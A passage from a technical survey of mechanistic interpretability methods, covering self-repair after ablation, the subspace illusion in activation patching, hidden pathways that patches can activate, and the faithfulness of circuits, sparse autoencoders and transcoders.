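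*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that later layers oppose earlier ones even without ablation. The paper compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written. When the researchers scaled the earlier layer's output up or down, the opposition changed almost linearly. In some layers, removing that output made the next layer write in the same direction as the removed output, which would compensate for the loss.

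This opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, an open research model, it was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%. But Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, the model family in which Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads, so it cannot explain every case of self-repair.

### Finding backups by removing other components first

A completely dormant backup looks irrelevant in the intact model, because ablating it changes nothing. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, therefore ablates every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of components *S*. A candidate *u* gets the score

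$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

where $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating *u* in the intact model, $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change from ablating it after *S* is gone, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, giving more weight to tokens the model considers likely.

The worked case uses the logit difference as a simpler measure. Ablating the backup has no effect while the head is present and an effect of 1.4 once the head is gone, so the backup scores 1.4. A component that always adds 1.0 scores 0. The erasing component scores −1.4, because ablating it has an effect only while the head is present. The method therefore ranks backups first and erasing components last.

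Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model and 76.7% for the best that used only the damaged model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depended on removing the right heads. With the Name Movers removed, holding LayerNorm fixed raised the figure from 94.1% to 98.3%, so the backup heads' response is not a LayerNorm effect.

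Gong and colleagues next tested whether the top eight heads could fill the gap in an incomplete circuit. They measured how much the logit difference changed when they removed the Name Movers from the full model and when they removed them from the circuit. Incompleteness is the difference between these two changes. The table also shows how closely the effect of removing each set of heads along with the Name Movers matched the effect of removing the known backup heads.

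| Heads added to the primary circuit | Incompleteness | Mismatch with removing the known backups, in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | – |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Top eight by effect in the damaged model only | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Eight random heads | 0.50 | 1.24 |

Conditional co-ablation cut incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, below the documented circuit's 0.30. But the heads that gave the lowest incompleteness were the worst match for the known backups when removed, so a low score doesn't prove that a method has found the right heads. A mismatch of 0.99 is large compared with the intact model's logit difference of 2.57, although Gong and colleagues call the match close.

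Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to carry more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, the heads chosen by the method completed circuits for repeated text better than random heads did. In five of those eight, they also did better than the model's next most important induction heads, which is a stricter comparison.

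Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent whether something is alive. It removes the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness, then searches the remaining connections for a replacement. In all four models, the new circuits recovered almost nothing. The search could still have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

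### Recovery through retraining

Self-repair happens within a single run and leaves the weights unchanged. After pruning, which permanently removes part of a network, the remaining parts can learn the missing function if the network is trained further. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using small models trained to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They ranked all neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, removed the top half and retrained the model.

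In the 66-million-parameter model DistilBERT, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After retraining for two passes through the training data, it rose to 0.915, a recovered fraction of 98%. The last layer's share of the neurons that responded most strongly to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's rose from 14% to 20%. Many of the neurons that responded most strongly after retraining had previously responded to related words. One had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

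Some of the shift was inevitable, because the pruning had removed the most responsive neurons and the last layer had the largest share of them. A neuron's response to place names doesn't prove that it produces the recovered answers. Showing that would require another ablation. The results for DistilGPT2 were less clear. Removing the selected neurons lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. After retraining, both versions exceeded their original scores, so the extra training did more than repair the damage.

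Retraining can also rebuild the original mechanism. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with wrong endings until the Name Movers stopped copying the right name. A few passes through correct sentences then restored the original mechanisms. The damaged heads were still in the network and could relearn their old roles, whereas Lo and colleagues had removed the neurons. Training only on correct sentences also changed some heads' roles. One backup head became a Name Mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

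In larger models, the amount of performance that further training restores depends on the ability and on the training data. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further training on Wikipedia text restored general next-token prediction well but helped less with factual questions. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) finds large gains in mathematics and coding after fine-tuning. In one Qwen coding model, versions that had lost 10% or 15% of the selected neurons ended up scoring higher than a version that had lost 5%, so the final score does not reliably show how much was removed.

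A pruned model's score can improve without its lost knowledge returning. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned Llama 3 models and found that the models lost the ability to follow instructions first. Removing 30% of the 8B model's structure lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 0.74 to 0.41, while its knowledge and reasoning scores declined more slowly. The researchers then trained pruned models to imitate a larger one. Most of the improvement was in following instructions, and general instruction data helped more than mathematics problems, even on a mathematics test. Some of the apparent loss of mathematical ability was therefore probably a failure to answer in the expected form.

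## When a patch works through a pathway the model does not normally use

The later components that compensate for an ablation are often already active in the intact model. A patch can also activate parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary prompts, because it combines part of an activation from one run with the rest from another, and ordinary prompts may never produce that combination. If one of these parts pushes the model towards the predicted answer, the experiment seems to confirm a hypothesis about the model's process, even though the model reached the answer through a different pathway.

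### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when an experimenter patches a single direction in activation space. Such a patch can change the answer only if the direction's value differs between the two prompts and later components respond to changes along it. A direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources:

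- a disconnected direction, whose value differs between the prompts but which later components ignore;
- a dormant direction, which can change the output but has the same value on both prompts.

Their example is a tiny network that copies a number *x* to its output. It has three hidden neurons with values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third does the copying.

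Suppose the network runs on *x* = 1 and the patch comes from a run on *x* = 5. The first two neurons are at (1, 0) in the first run and (5, 0) in the second. Patching along the diagonal between them, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives

$$h' = h_b + \big(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,v = (1, 0) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2)$$

where $h_b$ is the state being patched and $h_s$ is the source state. The second neuron is now at 2, a value it never has on any input. Its weight of 2 turns this into 4, which joins the 1 from the third neuron to make 5, the source run's answer.

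| Patched | First two neurons | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal between them | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The last two patches produce the same answer, but only the last one changes the neuron that normally carries the number. Patching the first two neurons completely does nothing, because it moves them to a state the network does enter.

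In general, let *d* be a disconnected direction and *m* a dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles. If *W* is the matrix that reads the activation, patching along $(d + m)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the matrix's output by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(d \cdot h_s - d \cdot h_b\big)\,W m$$

The difference between the prompts comes entirely from *d*, and the effect on the output comes entirely from *m*.

### The illusion in GPT-2

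Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. To find where the model represents which name comes first, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it gives the predicted answers. They searched the residual stream at one layer and the neurons of that layer's MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The patches came from prompts with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch would make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

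| Patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that the next matrix ignores is removed. Such parts are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is good evidence that a patch there can succeed even if the MLP has learned nothing about the order of the names.

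The residual stream direction passes the same check. Every direction in the stream can affect some later component, so "disconnected" here means having no effect on the Name Movers' queries. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching this direction also has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation without being illusory.

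Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. The neurons' values usually vary with the information passing through the residual stream, and some combination of neurons can write in the direction that the second component reads. By patching one direction of an MLP's neurons in GPT-2 XL, they changed the location the model gave for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction.

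They also showed that ROME's weight edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble an intervention on one direction. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion". They first argued that the test would also reject the correct explanation of the tiny network. The third neuron's direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

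However, that calculation uses a vector with length less than 1. Makelov and colleagues patched along the direction the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the discrepancy worse. The rescaled test doesn't help Makelov and colleagues here either, because the illusory diagonal also passes it. The output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, so every direction that affects the output has the same connected part.

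Wu and colleagues' second, geometric argument is that ordinary activations vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so a direction that describes this variation will often have a disconnected part. They agree that the pattern Makelov and colleagues describe in MLP layers will be common, but consider it a fact about how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of them right. They often get much higher rates with DAS, around 85% in one study of the Alpaca model, so they would treat 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of about 50% on the logit difference is large for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object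 that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the source prompt's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

Much of the disagreement is about what belongs to the model's process. The MLP may contain two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because the effect persists with random weights. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as an interesting discovery about hidden causal structure. On either view, a patch that restores the answer this way does not restore it through the steps that the intact model uses.

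Patching along a direction can mislead even when no part of the direction is dormant. Sutter and colleagues describe a language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no effect on anything. A separate direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. When patching along the diagonal between the gender neuron and the verb direction, changing "man" to "woman" makes the model continue with "are" instead of "is", as if gender determined the verb. The verb direction is active on ordinary sentences, so the patched state need not look unusual. Sutter and colleagues also found such "parasite features" in trained models, for verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear alignments slightly more flexible than rotations.

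### Why patches leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked how often interventions produce activations outside the model's natural range. They begin with a geometric argument. Suppose the natural activations for one answer fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

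Many swaps stay inside the region that activations normally occupy, but Grant and colleagues proved that if this region is convex, some swaps will leave it unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others. Activations rarely have this property, because features of text tend to occur together.

They then measured divergence for three methods. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, the second replaces activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and the third is a variant of DAS. They tested the first two in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the third in a 7-billion-parameter model. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into another. With all three methods, the altered activations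 were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

When a patch moves the model's internal state outside its natural range, the divergence is harmless to many claims if it lies in directions that later computation ignores. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is any part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

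Grant and colleagues give an example in which one patch does both. A small circuit chooses answer A if any of its three units is active, and B otherwise. Natural A inputs activate only the first or second unit, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B inputs to the two kinds of B input has these effects:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
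| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first works through a unit that no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues show that moving the state produced by the first patch to the nearest mixture of natural A states removes the patch's effect. The same correction also removes the effect of the second patch, which used a normal unit, so the correction alone does not show which patch used the normal unit.

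A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes, and testing every context is impossible. In an extension of the example, the patched input gives answer A in most contexts but gives a third answer, C, in a context where natural inputs would not.

Whether a divergence is harmful can depend on the claim. A hidden pathway may not matter if a researcher claims only that a direction can control the output, but it does matter if the claim is that the model normally uses that direction.

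As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average natural activation with the same values of the variables. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, alignments with less divergence also transferred better to new classes. But they note that patched activations closer to natural ones can still activate a hidden pathway, and they had no general method for identifying harmful cases.

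The software library *reward-lens* (2026), for studying models that score other models' answers, measures how far a patched activation lies from the usual ones. If the activation is unusual and the patch has at least 10% of the original effect, the library labels the divergence pernicious.

### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway, so nobody can check such warnings. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to trained models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

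Each planted unit reads one direction *u* of the input to a later MLP layer and computes

$$a(x) = \max\big(0,\; u \cdot x - b\big)$$

The threshold *b* is slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. If that value is 3.0 and the margin is 0.2, the unit is active only above 3.2, so it is silent on every benchmark prompt and the model's answers don't change. Only an intervention that pushes the state beyond the threshold activates it. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

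- Silent pathways are new units that write directly towards an answer.
- Hijacked pathways push one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the push over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including some in models without planted pathways. Where they had planted pathways, they ran each intervention both with the pathways on and with them off. An intervention that produced the predicted answer only with the pathways on was a wrong-mechanism success.

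### Why distance at the patched site fails

Liu and Chen scored each detection method by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. One of the two simplest methods measures the distance from the patched activation to its nearest natural neighbour, and the other measures the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations. On the pronoun task, both were worse than chance in every model, with scores of 0.21 to 0.46. On verb agreement, neither exceeded 0.62.

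Patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, normal-looking changes alter the answer, while genuine successes often need larger ones. The result depends partly on how strong they made the pathways, so it might not hold for real hidden pathways. More generally, distance from natural activations does not distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence.

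The distance measure used by *reward-lens* did better in some cases, but its scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. Grant and colleagues proposed a method that adds the unnatural part of the patched activation to natural activations and checks whether the output changes. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens after the patch:

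1. Run natural prompts for each answer, and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Run the patched model and note its answer.
3. Run it again with the same patch, but force each later neuron to stay within its natural range for that answer. Work layer by layer, so that later layers receive the corrected values.
4. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears, and divide by the typical preference on natural prompts.

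In symbols,

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median}\,|D_{\text{natural}}|}$$

where *D* is the logit difference after the patch. If the typical natural logit difference is 4, the patched one is 3 and clamping lowers it to −1, the score is 1. If the patch diverges only in directions that later layers ignore, clamping changes nothing and the score is 0.

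The table compares this test with the distance to a fitted surface. "Visible" covers the silent, hijacked and distributed pathways, which push individual neurons outside their natural ranges. The last column shows a version that first moves each layer's activation to the nearest point on a surface fitted through similar natural activations.

| Model and task | Distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Surface and clamping, in-range |
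|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
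| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Liu and Chen acknowledge that the high scores for visible pathways are an upper bound, because the test measures exactly the kind of activity they planted. In-range pathways are harder to detect. Fitting a surface helps in the larger models, but no method reliably detected these pathways on the pronoun task in Qwen. Individual scores are also unstable. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor lowered the clamping score from 0.86 to 0.76.

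### Searches that find the shortcut

A trained search is especially likely to find a hidden pathway because it is rewarded only for producing the predicted answer. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with visible pathways, more than half of the preference for the answer came from those pathways in 81% to 100% of its successes. On verb agreement, where the models' own signal is strong, the share of such successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

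They also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found or the 32 directions in which the activations vary most. If the model's real signal lies in those directions, any success must come from elsewhere. On the pronoun task, the restricted search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of prompts, depending on the model and pathway, and at least 76% of those successes relied mainly on the planted pathways.

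In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers largely corrected ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS). On the pronoun task, it reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not correct the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied mainly on those pathways. A high DAS success rate is therefore weak evidence about the model's usual process when an easier pathway is available.

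### How common is it in ordinary models?

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways, adding the IOI task in all but Pythia-1.4B. They flagged a success if its score was above 1, meaning clamping removed more than a typical natural preference. For ordinary patching, average-difference patching and DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

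The restricted search gave a different result in Qwen:

| Model and task | Main directions excluded | Successes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, all three tasks | 1 | 2,232 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 1 | 154 | 49 (32%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 4 | 155 | 47 (30%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 32 | 55 | 2 (4%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 1 | 71 | 10 (14%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 4 | 69 | 8 (12%) |
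| Qwen2.5-7B, IOI | 1 | 206 | 0 |

In Pythia, the real signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, which would fit Wu and colleagues' account. In Qwen, all the cases flagged with one or four directions excluded came from patches at the last token. In these cases, neurons that are active on natural prompts went beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without planted pathways, they cannot confirm which mechanism produced the answer. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later layers, which distorts the score.

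The low rates elsewhere don't show that hidden pathways are rare. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when they used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% when they used in-range ones. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention heads or at another position. In the two largest models, it covered only every second one of the later MLP layers.

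The location of the patches matters too. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions and recommended that researchers run DAS. The rate there was 0.8%, but it could be much higher among patches to MLP neurons, where the original dispute began.

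## When an explanation matches the output by a different computation

A circuit, or a network trained to replace part of a model, can reproduce the model's answers without containing the steps that produce them in the intact model. This can happen even without a hidden pathway. The circuit may score well because it still works with the replacement values around it, and the trained network may match the original's outputs through different intermediate steps.

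### How ablation can favour the worse circuit

Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and this context distortion can hurt one circuit more than another. Suppose one component outputs (a + b) × s, where s is a signal from elsewhere in the model that equals 1 on every ordinary prompt, and another outputs a + b − 1. If a = 2 and b = 3, the correct sum is 5.

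| Component | Output with s intact | Output with s set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b) × s | 5 | 0 |
| a + b − 1 | 4 | 4 |

A faithfulness test with zero ablation ranks the second component higher, although only the first is right in the intact model. Restoring s reverses the ranking. Mean ablation or resampling would have kept s at 1, but both can distort signals that vary between prompts.

Geng and colleagues tested whether this affects the circuits that automated searches find. They ran four search methods 30 times each on the IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym tasks, and made every circuit the same size as the published one. They then compared pairs of circuits found by the same method for the same task. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, as the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit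 gave the model's top answer or, in the greater-than task, a valid year. The table shows how often the more faithful circuit in a pair did worse on the second measure, when both tests used values from other prompts as replacements.

| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in those pairs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 15.9% | 1.82 |
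| EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC, which patches connections in turn | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep | 13.2% | 1.96 |

The losses are small. With 100 prompts, one percentage point is a single prompt, so sampling noise may explain some of the reversals. The two measures can also disagree for harmless reasons, since a tiny change in probabilities can change the top answer when two answers are nearly tied. The losses are larger when the faithfulness score is based on zero ablation. For Edge-SP, that score misranked 42.9% of pairs, with an average loss of 11.75 points.

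To test whether context distortion caused the reversals, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point and the same wrong ranking on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the ablated connections to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, ten at each of five sizes, and checked any successful selection on the second set of prompts. For 96 of the 100 pairs, the faithfulness score ranked the better circuit first on both sets with at least one selection.

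Small restorations were often enough. In 60 pairs, a selection of the smallest size worked, typically by restoring 17 connections into a single component. Resampling offered little protection, because an activation from a real prompt can still be wrong for the prompt that receives it. Of the 50 reversals found under resampling, 49 could be repaired.

This is good evidence that the context can determine which circuit ranks higher, but the 96% rate overstates how specific the effect is. A pair has only two possible rankings, and 50 attempts give many chances to find a selection that reverses the original ranking. The rate would be more informative if compared with how often the same search reverses correct rankings. Restored values may also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues use restoration as a diagnostic rather than a new score.

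Their standard for the better circuit is also behavioural. It measures agreement with the model's answers when the replacement values come from other prompts, so it also has some context distortion. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can pass without recovering the mechanism, and their results include likely examples. In one small model with a known mechanism, the true circuit agreed with the model 97.78% of the time. EAP-IG found 30 different circuits of the same size that averaged 100% agreement, and at most one of them can be the true circuit.

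### Agreement on one input

Adding 2 and 2 gives the same answer as multiplying them, so this one example cannot show which operation a system performs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) similarly argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a circuit and a model can compute very different functions that give the same output on one prompt.

They tested circuits of increasing size in GPT-2 small on a subject-verb agreement prompt and measured each circuit's unfaithfulness, the distance between the recovered fraction and 1. A circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but adding more connections raised it to about 80. If the small circuit had contained the main part of the model's computation, adding connections should have improved the match, so its low unfaithfulness was probably a coincidence.

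The value of 80 is misleading too. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that extreme scores usually occur on prompts where the model's own preference hardly changes between the clean and corrupted versions, which makes the denominator almost zero. Prompts with a small denominator generally had a smaller absolute gap between circuit and model, not a larger one. For single prompts, the researchers therefore propose a pessimistic score:

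$$\bar{U}(m) = \max_{\hat{m} \ge m} U(\hat{m})$$

Here $U(\hat{m})$ is the unfaithfulness of the circuit with $\hat{m}$ connections. A circuit gets a low pessimistic score only if every larger circuit also has low unfaithfulness, so the 31-connection circuit would score about 80 instead of 0.267.

Another test applied a circuit found on one prompt to a second prompt from the same task. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, and the circuit found on that prompt favoured the right form by 7 points. The circuit from the first prompt favoured the wrong form by 22 points, although it had recovered almost all of the model's preference on the first prompt.

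Testing many prompts makes a coincidental match much less likely, but Wu, Tonin and Cevher still describe ordinary faithfulness as a crude substitute for comparing algorithms, for which there is no agreed measure.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of a few features from a large set:

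$$x = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + \varepsilon$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$, which is zero for most features on any given token. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Training minimises the error while penalising the number or strength of active features.

A transcoder is structured like an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. It therefore replaces a computation, whereas an SAE describes the result of one. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, writes that researchers, himself included, underestimated how much this changed. An SAE with readable features and a small error is a valid description of what an activation contains, but a transcoder can have both and still compute the output differently from the layer it replaces.

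Researchers often judge these substitutes by loss recovered. They insert the reconstruction into the running model and measure how well the model still predicts text:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{substitute}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

$L_{\text{ablated}}$ is usually the loss after zeroing the same activations. Causal scrubbing has a score with the same name, but its baseline is a model with shuffled outputs.

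A high percentage of loss recovered can hide considerable damage because zero ablation raises the loss so much. Suppose the loss is 3.0 in the intact model, 11.0 after zero ablation and 3.4 with the substitute. The loss recovered is 7.6/8.0, or 95%, yet the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token has fallen by a third.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used a stricter test, replacing all the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model at once. The replacements were cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With 10 million features, the average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers had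 kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate, because replacing earlier layers alters the inputs to later ones.

### Restoring the reconstruction error

For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the transcoder's error at every layer and token, then add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. The resulting local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit exactly.

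This recovery is complete by construction, so it provides no evidence about the transcoder. Suppose a model adds a and b, and a poor substitute computes 2.3 × a instead. On 2 + 3, the substitute outputs 4.6, so the error is 0.4. Adding 0.4 back gives the right answer on that prompt only.

| Prompt | Model | Substitute | Substitute plus the saved 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 4 + 3 | 7 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
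| 2 + 6 | 8 | 4.6 | 5 |

SAE errors can carry a lot of the computation. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, studied a circuit of SAE features in the open model Gemma-2 2B. The task was to choose a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs destroyed the model's performance, while removing those of the MLP and attention SAEs did much less damage.

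The researchers' explanation was that later layers cannot compute the circuit's key features without the information in the errors. A commenter suggested instead that the reconstructions might put the model into an unfamiliar state that later layers handle badly, in which case restoring the errors merely returns the model to a normal state. But copying the errors from a prompt that called for the other verb form made that form more likely, which suggests that the errors contain information about the subject. The commenter agreed that this result weakened the alternative explanation, though both causes may contribute.

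SAE errors are also partly predictable. IAIFI, a US institute for research on AI and physics, describes work in which a linear function of the input predicted about half of their variance. The predictable part may consist of features the SAE has not yet learned, but the origin of the rest is less clear. The commenter proposed restoring each part separately. If the unpredictable part repaired the model and the predictable part did not, that would support the unfamiliar-state explanation.

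The study of SAE errors also shows how an average can overstate a feature circuit's faithfulness. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.833. The average fell to 0.526 when the researchers kept only prompts on which the model's logit difference exceeded 4, which removed most of the near-zero denominators from the faithfulness calculation. The circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

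### A feature that memorises one input

Olah built a small example in which a transcoder learns the wrong computation. The original network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. It does this with two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \max(0, x_i) + \max(0, -x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons as its features. Olah then made one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. With *p* making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature of the form

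$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \max(0,\; \lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

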